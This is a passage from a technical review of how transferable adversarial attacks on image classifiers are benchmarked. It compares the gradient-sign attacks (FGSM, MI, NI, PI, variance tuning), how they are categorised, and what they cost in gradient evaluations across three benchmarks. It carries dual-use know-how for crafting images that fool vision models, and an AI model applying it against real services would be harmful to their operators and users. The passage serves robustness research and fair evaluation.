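# Fair evaluation of transferable adversarial attacks on image classifiers

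## What a transfer attack is and how its success is measured

An adversarial image is a picture with small, calculated changes to its pixels that cause a neural network to mislabel it, although a person would still see the same object. These changes are easiest to calculate for an attacker who has the network's architecture and trained weights. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the network's error, and change each pixel in the direction that increases it. But many networks worth attacking are available only through a web service, and their owners publish neither the architecture nor the weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the changes on a different network that they do have, then sends the altered image to the target network.

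The attacker computes gradients on one network, the surrogate model, and gives the finished image to another, the victim model. Some papers call the surrogate the "substitute" or "source" model and the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target label explained below. In most experiments both models are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

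The simplest transfer attacks do not work very well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a basic ten-step attack on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.6% of the resulting images. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, mislabelled 36.5% of them, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design, mislabelled only 7.5%. A likely reason is that networks of similar accuracy can have very different boundaries between classes, so an attack can settle on changes that exploit a quirk of the surrogate and have little effect on other networks.

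Researchers have published well over a hundred attacks that try to close this gap, and a paper introducing a new one usually includes a table in which it outperforms earlier attacks. The fairness of these comparisons depends on a few settings that are easy to overlook.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker without the victim model's weights can send it many trial images and adjust each one based on the model's outputs. But the model's operator could flag the failed attempts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that a transfer attack needs no such attempts on the victim.

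Experiments usually assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that the attacker knows nothing else about the victim. The surrogate and the victim have therefore typically learned from the same photographs. A commercial service may have been trained on different images, so high success rates between two ImageNet classifiers should not be read as success rates against products.

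An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives the image any label other than the true one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "harp" for a photograph of a dog. Targeted attacks are much harder because only a few of the many changes that produce a wrong label produce the chosen one. Wang and colleagues' tables allow a fairly direct comparison for DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image before each gradient computation. The untargeted version made VGG-16 mislabel 98.7% of images. The targeted version produced the chosen label on 20.7%, even though it ran for 300 steps rather than ten.

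### From a gradient to an altered image

Nearly all of these attacks work under a perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The usual limit is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, often written 16/255, or about 6% of the range. This way of measuring the change is called the L∞ norm.

Within the limit, the attacker looks for the image on which the surrogate does worst:

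maximise L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one, y the true label and f the surrogate. L is the loss, which training reduces. It is large when the network gives the true label a low probability.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient, which has one number for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, +1 or −1, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full ε.

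The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each:

x₀ = x
xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Clip pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 255. A common choice is α = ε/T, which makes the steps add up to exactly ε. Each update is one iteration. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step to make the loss for that label small.

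If a pixel has the value 120, the limit is 16 and there are ten iterations, then α = 1.6 and the pixel may end anywhere between 104 and 136. A first gradient of +0.003 or +0.3 has the sign +1, so either would raise the pixel to 121.6. If the second gradient is negative, the pixel drops back to 120. Ten positive gradients in a row would take it to 136, the highest value the limit allows, which FGSM would reach in a single step. With a limit of 8 and steps of 1, the pixel would reach 128 after eight positive gradients, and Clip would cancel any increase beyond that.

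Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as I-FGSM. Li and colleagues use the name I-FGSM when the attack starts from the original image and PGD when it starts from a randomly shifted one. Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD but define it as starting from the original image, so the names are not consistent across papers. The inconsistency matters little, because the two performed about equally well in Li and colleagues' tests, with PGD slightly worse in most cases.

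A third attack, MI-FGSM, matters here because so many later methods build on it. It adds momentum, a running sum of earlier gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The factor μ sets how much of the previous sum is kept, and the division puts gradients from different iterations on a common scale. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over three iterations are 3, 2 and −1, and μ is 1. I-FGSM moves the pixel up twice and then down, while MI-FGSM uses the sums 3, 5 and 4 and moves it up all three times. The backbone attack is the basic method, such as I-FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM, to which researchers add a new technique. The choice of backbone affects the final score, so new techniques tested on different backbones are hard to compare.

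### The transfer success rate

For an untargeted attack on N test images, the transfer success rate is the share that the victim labels wrongly:

success rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[ f(x′ₙ) ≠ yₙ ]

In this formula, f is the victim model. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′ₙ) = tₙ, where tₙ is the chosen label.

The formula is simple, but using it requires several decisions, such as which networks to average over. Zhao and colleagues note that success on the surrogate has no bearing on transfer, yet the "average" column in Wang and colleagues' tables includes it. The column gives one-step FGSM 30.3% and ten-step I-FGSM 27.7%. Without ResNet-50, the surrogate, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. With the surrogate included, the gap looks small largely because I-FGSM scores almost perfectly on it. FGSM did better on each of the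 seven undefended victims.

The count also includes any image that the victim already mislabelled before the attack (its clean error), unless the experimenters removed such images first.

The size of the test set also affects how precisely success is measured. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error from random image selection is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000. The difference between two attacks tested on the same images is usually somewhat less noisy than these figures suggest, because the attacks tend to succeed on many of the same images, but a one-point lead on 1,000 images is still weak evidence. Some attacks also add randomness. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images and found that 16 of their 23 attacks gave identical results each time, while success rates for the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3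 points. They also report that none of the original papers for those 23 attacks contains any statistical analysis.

Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so they cannot hold the value 121.6 from the example above. Wang and colleagues observe that several studies test the unrounded values, and they recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it on the victim model.

Papers should also report the perturbation limit with every success rate. When Zhao and colleagues halved the limit from 16 to 8, the success rate of plain PGD with ResNet-50 as the source model fell from 79.6% to 53.9% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and from 21.2% to 12.7% on a vision transformer.

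### Counting the cost in gradient evaluations

Each gradient requires a backward pass through the surrogate, and this is where most of the computing time of an iterative attack goes. A convenient measure of cost is therefore:

gradient evaluations = iterations × gradients per iteration

MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration, so ten iterations take 10 gradient evaluations per image. Variance tuning (VT), a 2021 method, also computes gradients at randomly shifted versions of the image, 20 of them per iteration by Li and colleagues' count, so ten iterations take 200. Reporting "ten iterations" would be accurate for both attacks, even though VT uses twenty times as many gradient evaluations.

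The extra gradients help by smoothing out directions that happen to work at one exact image but not near it. A results table is misleading if this gain is attributed to something else. VT is presented as correcting the gradient by its local variance, meaning the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image itself. But in the update as Wang and colleagues write it, the attack adds this correction to the gradient at the image, so the two copies of that gradient cancel and leave only the neighbourhood average. (They would not cancel exactly if the correction were carried over from the previous iteration.) Plain averaging should therefore do about as well. Li and colleagues tested this with a baseline that adds random noise to the image and averages the same number of gradients, and it did better than VT.

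A comparison is unfair when researchers average many gradients per iteration for a new attack, use a single gradient for an old one, and credit the difference in results to the new idea. Zhao and colleagues give an example with VT and Diverse Inputs (DI), a 2019 attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient is computed. They count input copies, which are the transformed versions of the image whose gradients an attack averages in one iteration. VT with 20 copies beat DI with one copy by about three points, but when DI also had 20 copies, it beat VT by nearly eight points.

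A comparison in which attacks share the same values of the settings they have in common is a matched comparison. Equal gradient evaluations are a sensible part of that, though they do not settle everything. An old attack could spend a budget of 200 on 200 iterations or on ten iterations with 20 copies, and the results need not be the same. The unit also leaves some costs out:

- A gradient through a large vision transformer takes longer than one through ResNet-50.
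- Some attacks retrain or fine-tune the surrogate first, and that bill does not appear in the count per image.
- Attacks that train a separate network to produce perturbations need no gradients at all for a new image, only one forward pass, but the training can be expensive.

Wang and colleagues ask future papers to state how much computation each attack uses. Their own tables list success rates but not computation, so readers have to work out from each method's description how many gradients it computes.

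### Three benchmarks and their settings

In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) objected that studies tested attacks at only one or a few parameter settings, which they called "parameter overfitting". The sizes of the perturbations also varied by orders of magnitude between attacks, so a fixed threshold could favour one attack by accident. They instead ran each attack at deliberately strong settings, clipped the result to a series of limits from 0 to 150 in steps of 5, rounded to whole numbers, and compared the victim models' accuracy at each limit. The study was small, with three attacks and just under 500 images. They also chose the strong settings by hand because a systematic search was too slow, so some of the original problem remains.

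In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) complained that researchers often stacked new methods on old ones without fully comparing them to similar methods. They also found some comparisons unfair because the attacks used unequal numbers of input copies, and they warned against stopping attacks after too few iterations. Their paper was the first version of the benchmark TransferAttackEval. A 2023 paper expanded it, and the journal version came out in 2025. Li and colleagues published another benchmark, TA-Bench, in 2023. Wang and colleagues' TransferAttack is the newest and by far the largest of the three.

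| | TA-Bench | TransferAttackEval | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | more than 30 | 23 | more than 100 |
| Categories | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Surrogates | 10 networks in turn; ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 alone for some categories | ResNet-50 for the main results; Inception-v3 and others in side experiments | ResNet-50 by default; ViT for transformer-specific attacks; four networks together for ensembles |
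| Victims | the other 9 networks, plus 15 more | 4 undefended networks, 11 defences | 7 other undefended networks, 5 defences |
| Test images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | 16/255 (8/255 in extra tables) | 16/255 |
| Iterations | 100, step size 1/255 | 50; 10 for gradient attacks | 10, or 300 if targeted; step size 1.6/255 |
| Input copies | 1, except where an attack averages by design | 5 for input-transformation attacks | set attack by attack |
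| Backbone | I-FGSM, then a stronger combined attack | PGD, with only the core technique of each attack added | MI-FGSM, unless the attack replaces the optimiser |
| Score | victim accuracy | success rate | success rate |

TA-Bench's score is the victim's accuracy under attack, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Li and colleagues used only images that all ten main networks label correctly, so for those networks an accuracy of 42% is a success rate of 58%. They average accuracy first over victims and then over surrogates, and they also report results for the best and worst surrogates. The conference abstract of *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* gives the number of models as 10, while the full paper's abstract gives 25 because it includes the fifteen extra victims.

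TA-Bench's second backbone combines momentum with four kinds of random change: noise on the image, resizing with padding, shifting, and dropping patches of the perturbation. Li and colleagues chose it after searching many combinations. They reasoned that a new technique that helps only a weak backbone may be adding something a better backbone already has.

TransferAttackEval uses the same settings within each category of attack but different settings across categories. A momentum attack at 10 iterations uses 10 gradient evaluations per image, while DI at 50 iterations with five copies uses 250. Zhao and colleagues chose these values because momentum attacks stopped improving after about ten iterations in their tests and the others did not. As a result, attacks from different categories in their main table can differ by a factor of 25 in gradient evaluations. TransferAttack uses the same number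 of iterations for most attacks, but the number of gradient evaluations per iteration still varies.

All three teams ran some form of the basic iterative attack from ResNet-50, but their success rates differ widely. Averaged over undefended victims, the attack succeeds on about 12% of images in TA-Bench, 20% in TransferAttack and 54% in TransferAttackEval. TA-Bench's halved perturbation limit probably explains part of its low figure, and the teams used different victims. But TransferAttack and TransferAttackEval differ even on a victim they share, Inception-v3, at the same limit of 16/255, with rates of 17.7% and 43.6%. The remaining possible causes are the number of iterations (10 in TransferAttack and most likely 50 in TransferAttackEval), the choice of images and the trained weights of the networks. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights from the torchvision software library,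 which they describe as more robust, and other weights could give quite different rates. Neither paper isolates these factors, so a success rate from one benchmark cannot be compared with a success rate from another, even when the attack, the surrogate and the victim have the same names.

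## Sorting attacks so that like is compared with like

Matching settings across attacks is only useful when the attacks share those settings. DI resizes and pads copies of the image, so an experimenter can give it five copies or twenty. An attack that trains a network to produce perturbations has no copies or iterations per image to match. A benchmark designer therefore has to decide which attacks to compare before matching their settings, and TransferAttackEval and TransferAttack group attacks differently in at least one important case.

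### One changed part per category

The categories in TransferAttackEval follow the steps of an ordinary iterative attack: put the image through the surrogate, compute the loss, take its gradient and update the image. In the basic attack, the gradient at iteration t is

gₜ = ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)

Zhao and colleagues define four categories by the part of this procedure that an attack changes:

- **Gradient stabilisation** combines the gradient with gradients from other iterations. The momentum in MI-FGSM is the simplest example.
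- **Input augmentation** replaces xₜ with T(xₜ), where T is a transformation that should leave the object recognisable, such as resizing or shifting.
- **Feature disruption** replaces the loss. Most of these attacks push the surrogate's internal description of the image, taken from a layer in the middle of the network, as far as possible from its description of the original.
- **Surrogate refinement** replaces f with a modified network f′, for example one retrained on adversarial images.

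In a fifth category, generative modelling, the attacker trains a generator against a fixed classifier and uses it to produce the perturbations, instead of following the procedure used in the other categories.

Each attack belongs to exactly one category. Many attacks add techniques borrowed from elsewhere, which Zhao and colleagues remove before testing. Any difference in results between two attacks in a category should then come from how each changes the same part of the attack process.

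Some attacks fit these categories less neatly. NI, a variant of MI-FGSM, computes the gradient at xₜ + α·gₜ₋₁, where gₜ₋₁ is the momentum so far. That point is a shifted image, so NI technically changes the input too. It differs from input augmentation because earlier gradients determine the shift, whereas DI picks its resizing at random. TI is an input-augmentation attack based on small shifts of the image, but it was introduced with a shortcut that computes one gradient on the unshifted image and then smooths it. Someone who saw only that code would probably call TI a gradient method. FIA, a feature-disruption attack, also borrows from input augmentation, since it uses 30 randomly masked copies of the image to estimate which features matter.

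### Five categories or six

Wang and colleagues sort their much larger collection along similar lines, but add a category for ensembles, meaning attacks on several surrogates together.

| What the attack changes | TransferAttackEval | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | Gradient stabilisation | Gradient-based |
| Input image | Input augmentation | Input transformation-based |
| Loss | Feature disruption | Advanced objective function |
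| Surrogate model | Surrogate refinement | Model-related |
| Number of surrogates | Left out | Ensemble-based |
| Whole procedure, using a trained generator | Generative modelling | Generation-based |

Zhao and colleagues say they left ensembles out of the 2022 version of their benchmark because the technique is generally applicable and normally needs several surrogates. Both points are reasonable. An attacker can run MI-FGSM or DI on four networks as easily as on one, so the number of surrogates is arguably a setting, like the number of iterations. But there are competing ways to combine the networks, and it makes sense to compare those with each other. It would be unfair to rank an attack that uses four surrogates alongside attacks that use one and credit the whole gap to the combining method.

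Some attacks could fit more than one category. In "Ghost Networks", the attacker derives variants from a single trained network and attacks them as a group, so the method could be classed as an ensemble attack or as a modification of one surrogate.

Wang and colleagues also separate targeted from untargeted attacks before they apply the six categories. Zhao and colleagues test mainly for untargeted success, but they include TTP, a generator designed for targeted attacks, alongside four generators without that restriction. They count any wrong label that TTP causes as a success, which is legitimate but does not measure performance on the task TTP was built for.

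### Variance tuning in two categories

The clearest disagreement concerns variance tuning (VT), which already appeared above as an example of hidden computing cost. Xiaosen Wang and Kun He introduced it in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021). Combined with MI-FGSM, it goes by the name VMI-FGSM. At each iteration the attacker computes

vₜ = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(xₜ + rᵢ), y) − ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)

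where each rᵢ is random noise and N is 20. The noise on each pixel value can reach 1.5ε in either direction, or 24 on the 255 scale when the limit is 16. Despite the name, vₜ is not a variance in the statistical sense.

The attacker then adds the value from the previous iteration to the current gradient:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) + vₜ₋₁) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) + vₜ₋₁‖₁

Written this way, VT looks like a correction to the gradient, and Wang and He present it as an improvement to gradient-based attacks. Wang and colleagues also classify it as gradient-based in TransferAttack, which is to be expected because Xiaosen Wang is the first author of both papers.

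But the correction can also be multiplied out:

∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) + vₜ₋₁ = (average gradient over noisy copies of xₜ₋₁) + (∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) − ∇ₓL(f(xₜ₋₁), y))

The first bracket is ordinary input augmentation, where the transformation T adds noise and the attacker averages over N noisy copies. Only the second bracket, the change in the plain gradient since the last iteration, is specific to VT. As explained earlier, Wang and colleagues use vₜ instead of vₜ₋₁, which leaves only the average, so their equations for this gradient method are pure input augmentation.

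The two versions can push the same pixel in opposite directions. Suppose that at the previous iteration the pixel's plain gradient was 4 and its average over noisy copies was 2, so the correction is −2. Now the plain gradient is −1 and the average is still 2. Leaving momentum aside, the original version uses −1 − 2 = −3 and pushes the pixel down, while the version in TransferAttack uses 2 and pushes it up. It is unclear how often this happens on real images, but the noise-averaging baseline beat VT in TA-Bench, which suggests that the extra term does not help much.

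Zhao and colleagues describe VT as adding uniform noise to several copies of the image and averaging their gradients. They put it under input augmentation, which seems to describe the attack better than gradient stabilisation does. This fits their 2022 rule, which sorts attacks by their core working mechanism. It fits less well with the rule in the later version of their paper, which sorts attacks by the technique that each attack's original paper claimed as its key contribution. Under that rule, VT should have moved to gradient stabilisation.

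Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) propose a closely related attack in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They also add noise to copies of the image and combine the resulting gradients, but they take the sign of each gradient before summing, so every copy counts equally at each pixel. With gradients of 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1 from three copies, plain averaging raises the pixel and summing the signs lowers it. They call this aggregating attack directions. They use Gaussian noise by default but say that uniform noise, the kind in VT, works equally well. They note that without the signs their method reduces to an earlier one by Wu and Zhu, which they describe as smoothing the loss surface. Researchers have therefore described averaging gradients over noisy copies as smoothing a surface, aggregating directions, tuning a variance and augmenting an input.

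The label matters mainly because it determines which attacks VT is compared with. As a gradient-based attack, VT is compared with MI-FGSM and NI, which compute one gradient per iteration, and it beats them easily. DI beats it when VT is instead grouped with input-augmentation attacks such as DI and TI, all using the same number of copies. Wang and He used MI-FGSM and NI as their baselines. They treated DI, TI and SI (an attack that averages over dimmed copies of the image) as techniques to combine with VT, so their experiments could not show whether adding noise was a better use of 20 copies than resizing.

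An attack's category also determines which settings the experimenter makes equal. TransferAttackEval runs input augmentation attacks, including VT, for 50 iterations with five copies. If Zhao and colleagues had called VT a gradient method, it would have run for ten iterations, and no rule would have fixed its number of copies. A matched comparison should group attacks that share a setting that strongly affects the result. VT and DI share the number of copies, so they belong in the same group, whatever VT's inventors called it.

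TransferAttackEval and TransferAttack use the name PI for two almost unrelated attacks, so anyone merging their tables by attack name would unknowingly treat them as the same. In TransferAttackEval, PI stands for "pre-gradient guided iterative", a variant of NI that looks ahead using only the last iteration's gradient instead of the whole momentum. In TransferAttack, PI-FGSM is the patch-wise attack, which takes enlarged steps and, when a pixel would exceed the perturbation limit, spreads the excess over neighbouring pixels. The nearest relative of look-ahead PI in TransferAttack is EMI-FGSM ("enhanced momentum"), which averages gradients at several points along the previous direction. Both probably come from the same paper, whose title contains "enhanced momentum".

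### Can a classifier recognise the categories?

Despite the borderline cases, Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that the categories describe more than how researchers like to write their formulas. They altered 500 photographs with each of 24 attacks (their 23 plus plain PGD), which gave 12,000 adversarial images. They then trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to identify the attack from the image, using 400 images per attack for training and 100 for testing.

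The network identified the right attack for 60.43% of the test images, compared with about 4% (1 in 24) for random guessing. It picked an attack from the right category for 75.61%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that their categories are reliable.

The 75.61% accuracy for categories can't be judged by the same standard as the 60.43% for individual attacks. Naming the right attack automatically gives the right category, so category accuracy can never be lower. Chance is also much higher, at about 19% if the network guesses attacks at random and PGD counts as its own category. The wrong answers are more informative. About 38% of them were still in the right category, compared with roughly 16% if they had been spread evenly over the other attacks. So attacks in the same category do resemble each other, though most wrong answers were still in a different category.

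The resemblance is also very uneven. Zhao and colleagues printed the full grid of answers from the 2022 run of the experiment, whose overall accuracy was slightly different. Adding up the answers by category gives:

| True category | Test images | Assigned to the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stabilisation | 300 | 98% |
| Input augmentation | 500 | 39% |
| Feature disruption | 500 | 84% |
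| Surrogate refinement | 500 | 77% |
| Generative modelling | 500 | almost 100% |

The gradient attacks look so alike that the network labelled 78 of the 100 look-ahead PI images as NI. Input-augmentation attacks hardly look like a family. The network assigned more than a fifth of their images to gradient stabilisation and slightly more to surrogate refinement.

This grid does not settle where VT belongs. The network recognised 23 of VT's 100 images as VT and assigned 13 to other input-augmentation attacks and 31 to gradient stabilisation. The last figure appears to support Wang and colleagues, but the network also assigned 35 images from Admix to gradient stabilisation, and nobody considers Admix, which mixes in pictures from other classes, a gradient method. The network seems to have given the NI label in particular to many images that it could not place.

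The network may have achieved its two near-perfect scores by recognising the settings that Zhao and colleagues gave each category, as well as the technique that defines it. The gradient attacks ran for fewer iterations than the other iterative attacks, and the generators were trained against ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50. Running every iterative attack for the same number of iterations would help to separate these explanations.

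Zhao and colleagues also tried to identify the attack from the victim's wrong answers alone. A simpler classifier, given only the victim's five most likely labels, was right 18.5% of the time. CDA, one of the generators, is easy to identify this way because it made the victim label almost everything "harp". Gradient and input-augmentation attacks both spread their wrong labels fairly evenly across classes, so the labels are of little help in telling those two categories apart.

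Even a perfect score would show only that the attacks in a category leave similar traces, which is not quite what makes a comparison fair. DI and VT leave rather different traces, but both average over copies, so an experimenter can compare them using the same number of copies. This makes the input-augmentation category useful, even though it has the weakest visual signature.

### Comparing within categories and combining across them

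Comparing attacks within a category is useful because it shows whether a new technique can replace an old one. For example, a new input transformation is naturally compared with resizing, using the same number of copies for both. Beating an attack that changes the loss does not show whether the new transformation works better than resizing.

Zhao and colleagues found that researchers left out comparisons with similar attacks about half the time, and that no earlier paper on their list considered more than 11 attacks. Their main example is TI, which, like DI, transforms the input at random. Both attacks appeared at the same conference in 2019. The TI paper combined them into an attack called TI-DIM but did not compare them directly. When Zhao and colleagues did, TI was consistently worse.

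Adding a new technique to an old one can also give the old one more resources. Huang and colleagues combine their noise averaging with DI by adding noise to each copy of the image, then resizing and padding it at random. This gives the combined attack many random resizings per iteration, while ordinary DI has one, so a better score could come from the noise or from the extra resizings. The proper control would be DI with the same number of copies and no noise, which is again a comparison within the category.

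Comparing attacks only within categories seems to me insufficient for estimating risk. Attackers will use whatever fools the victim, so a defender needs to know the strongest attack of any kind. That could be a generator that beats the best input transformation, or a combination of three techniques that each look mediocre alone. Neither benchmark fully addresses this. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave combinations from different categories out of their evaluation. Zhao and colleagues list all their attacks in one table, but with the unequal budgets described earlier.

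Comparisons within categories could still help an attacker choose which techniques to combine. Choosing one attack from each of the four iterative categories in TransferAttackEval gives 3 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 375 combinations. If the best attack in each category stays the best whatever it is paired with, 18 separate tests are enough to find the strongest combination. They are not enough if techniques interfere with each other, which is quite plausible. Momentum and input copies, for example, both work partly by averaging out quirks of individual gradients, so an attack that already uses one may gain less from the other.

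Zhao and colleagues ran a limited check of this. They added DI or MI to attacks from other categories and found that the order within each category remained largely unchanged. This makes it less likely that their rankings result only from testing each technique alone. But they added only two attacks, both early ones, and the order can stay the same even if the gaps between attacks nearly disappear. The check also doesn't show which combination across categories is strongest. Zhao and colleagues add that combining more attacks takes more computation and makes the changes to the image easier to see, so comparing combinations on success rate alone may be unfair.

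## Gradient-based attacks and the number of iterations

The three simplest gradient-based attacks differ in only one term of the update, so they are a good place to start comparing within a category. If G(z) is the surrogate's gradient at an image z, divided by its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values), their momentum sums are:

MI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G(xₜ)
NI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ)
PI: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G(xₜ + α · G(xₜ₋₁))

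Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced the first of these, MI-FGSM, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. Using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ten iterations, they tried values of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Transfer success peaked at about 1, where g is the sum of all the gradients so far. Momentum raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 16.2% to 35.6% without any extra gradient evaluations. Successive updates also pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it, which Dong and colleagues argue helps the attack escape small regions where the loss is high only on the surrogate.

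NI, named after Nesterov's optimisation method, computes each gradient at a point shifted ahead along the whole momentum, while PI shifts along only the last gradient. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient has been +1 for five iterations, with α = 1.6 and μ = 1. The running sum is 5, so NI computes its next gradient with that pixel raised by another 8 levels, and PI with it raised by another 1.6. After ten such iterations, NI's shift is 16 levels, although the pixel's change has already reached a limit of 16.

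The scaling matters more for NI and PI than for MI. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so dividing by the L1 norm leaves gradients with an average size of about 0.000007 per value. This doesn't affect MI, which uses only the sign of the sum, but it would make the look-ahead in NI and PI so small that it had almost no effect. The example above therefore assumes that gradients are divided by their mean absolute value, which gives them an average size of 1.

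### The best look-ahead is a short one

Zhao and colleagues found that both look-ahead attacks, NI and PI, beat MI, but NI beat PI only in the first few iterations. With ten iterations and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate on their four undefended victim models was 62.8% for MI, 65.4% for NI and 69.8% for PI.

They then varied the number of previous gradients in the look-ahead from 1 (PI) to 100 (NI). Success was highest with one gradient and fell as they added more, probably because a sum of many gradients takes the look-ahead too far from the current image. The experiment does not establish this, because adding gradients changes both the direction and the length of the look-ahead. Rescaling every look-ahead to the same length would show whether older gradients themselves reduce success.

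As written, PI's formula needs two gradients per iteration, one at the previous image and one at the look-ahead point, while MI and NI each need only one. An attacker can avoid computing the second gradient by reusing the one from the previous look-ahead point. Zhao and colleagues describe PI as using the last iteration's gradients, which suggests that they did this. If they did not, PI needed twice as many gradient computations as NI to achieve its lead.

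### Success against iterations

Zhao and colleagues plotted attack success against the number of iterations. All three momentum attacks levelled off within ten iterations, and running them longer sometimes lowered their success. Attacks in the other iterative categories were still improving at ten iterations. The decline in momentum attacks also appeared with three other surrogates and on two harder victims, a vision transformer and PubDef (a classifier trained specifically to resist transfer attacks).

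Zhao and colleagues call the decline overfitting to the surrogate, but the choice of μ may also contribute. With μ = 1, gradients never lose weight, so at iteration 51 the new gradient is one of 51 equally weighted terms and can rarely change the sign of the sum. The attack therefore mostly keeps moving in directions set much earlier. With μ = 0.9, a gradient from 22 iterations ago would have less than a tenth of the weight of a new one. Dong and colleagues chose μ = 1 from ten-iteration runs, and Zhao and colleagues kept that value, but a smaller μ might well suit longer runs.

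Any single iteration count favours some attacks. At ten iterations, momentum attacks are near their peak, but the others are still improving. Running a hundred iterations, as TA-Bench does, gives the slower attacks time to improve but could take a momentum attack past its peak. Zhao and colleagues give momentum attacks fewer iterations than the rest, and recommend plotting the full curve of transfer success against iterations for any new attack.

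The two larger benchmarks suggest how much the number of iterations can matter. On Inception-v3, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 17.7% for the plain attack and 37.4% for MI, more than twice as high. In TransferAttackEval, where the plain attack probably had more iterations than MI, the rates are 43.6% and 55.8%. MI still has the higher rate, but by a much smaller ratio. Other differences between the benchmarks may also contribute to the smaller ratio.

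### Step size changes what an iteration does

An experimenter who runs an attack for more iterations can either keep the step size fixed, which lets each pixel move further in total, or shrink it so that the steps still add up to ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes I-FGSM from PGD by step size. I-FGSM uses a step of ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, and so stays within ε automatically, whereas PGD has a free step size and needs clipping.

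Suppose that six out of every ten gradients at some pixel are positive, and ε is 16:

| Iterations | Step size | Steps up and down | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 6 up, 4 down | 3.2 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 30 up, 20 down | 3.2 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 30 up, 20 down | up to 16 |

If the step size shrinks as the number of iterations grows, running five times as many iterations leaves the pixel in the same place. With a fixed step size, the extra iterations can move the pixel all the way to the perturbation limit, even if the gradients agree only weakly. With momentum, the pixel can reach the limit in ten iterations, because it moves up at every iteration as long as the running sum of gradients stays positive. This may be why attacks with momentum stop improving early while attacks without it keep improving.

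The choice of step size may also explain why Dong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the finding that most attacks need longer runs. They found that I-FGSM's transfer success gradually fell as they increased the number of iterations from 1 to 10. But their algorithm sets α = ε/T, so the steps shrink as iterations are added. Their single-iteration attack moved nearly every pixel by 16 levels, while the ten-iteration version moved a pixel that far only if all ten gradients had the same sign there. Some of what looks like overfitting could therefore be the effect of a smaller perturbation. Zhao and colleagues' table of attack settings gives μ for the momentum attacks but no step size, so it is unclear whether their curve used a fixed step size or one that shrinks with T.

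Dong and colleagues suggest that steadier directions may help by producing larger perturbations. Zhao and colleagues' measurements partly support this, because MI's mean squared pixel change was about twice that of plain PGD under the same limit. But NI and PI changed the image less than MI did and still transferred better on average, so perturbation size cannot fully explain the differences in transfer.

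A useful check is to multiply the step size by the number of iterations and divide by ε. The result is 1 for the untargeted attacks in TransferAttack and 12.5 for those in TA-Bench. At 1, an attack has no spare movement with which to reverse an early mistake and still reach the limit. Several attacks in TransferAttack get around this by taking larger steps:

- VA-I-FGSM uses a larger step, lets the image leave the perturbation limit during the attack and adds gradients from other classes. It averages 32.3%, against 27.7% for I-FGSM.
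- GI-FGSM takes several large steps at the start to build up its momentum and averages 44.7%, against 38.3% for MI-FGSM.
- PI-FGSM, the patch-wise attack, amplifies its steps and also averages 44.7%.

Each also has other new features, but Wang and colleagues' table has no I-FGSM or MI-FGSM row with a larger step, which would be the obvious control. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 1 to 40 with a fixed step of 1, so the number of iterations grew with the limit.

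### Averaging gradients and looking for flat regions

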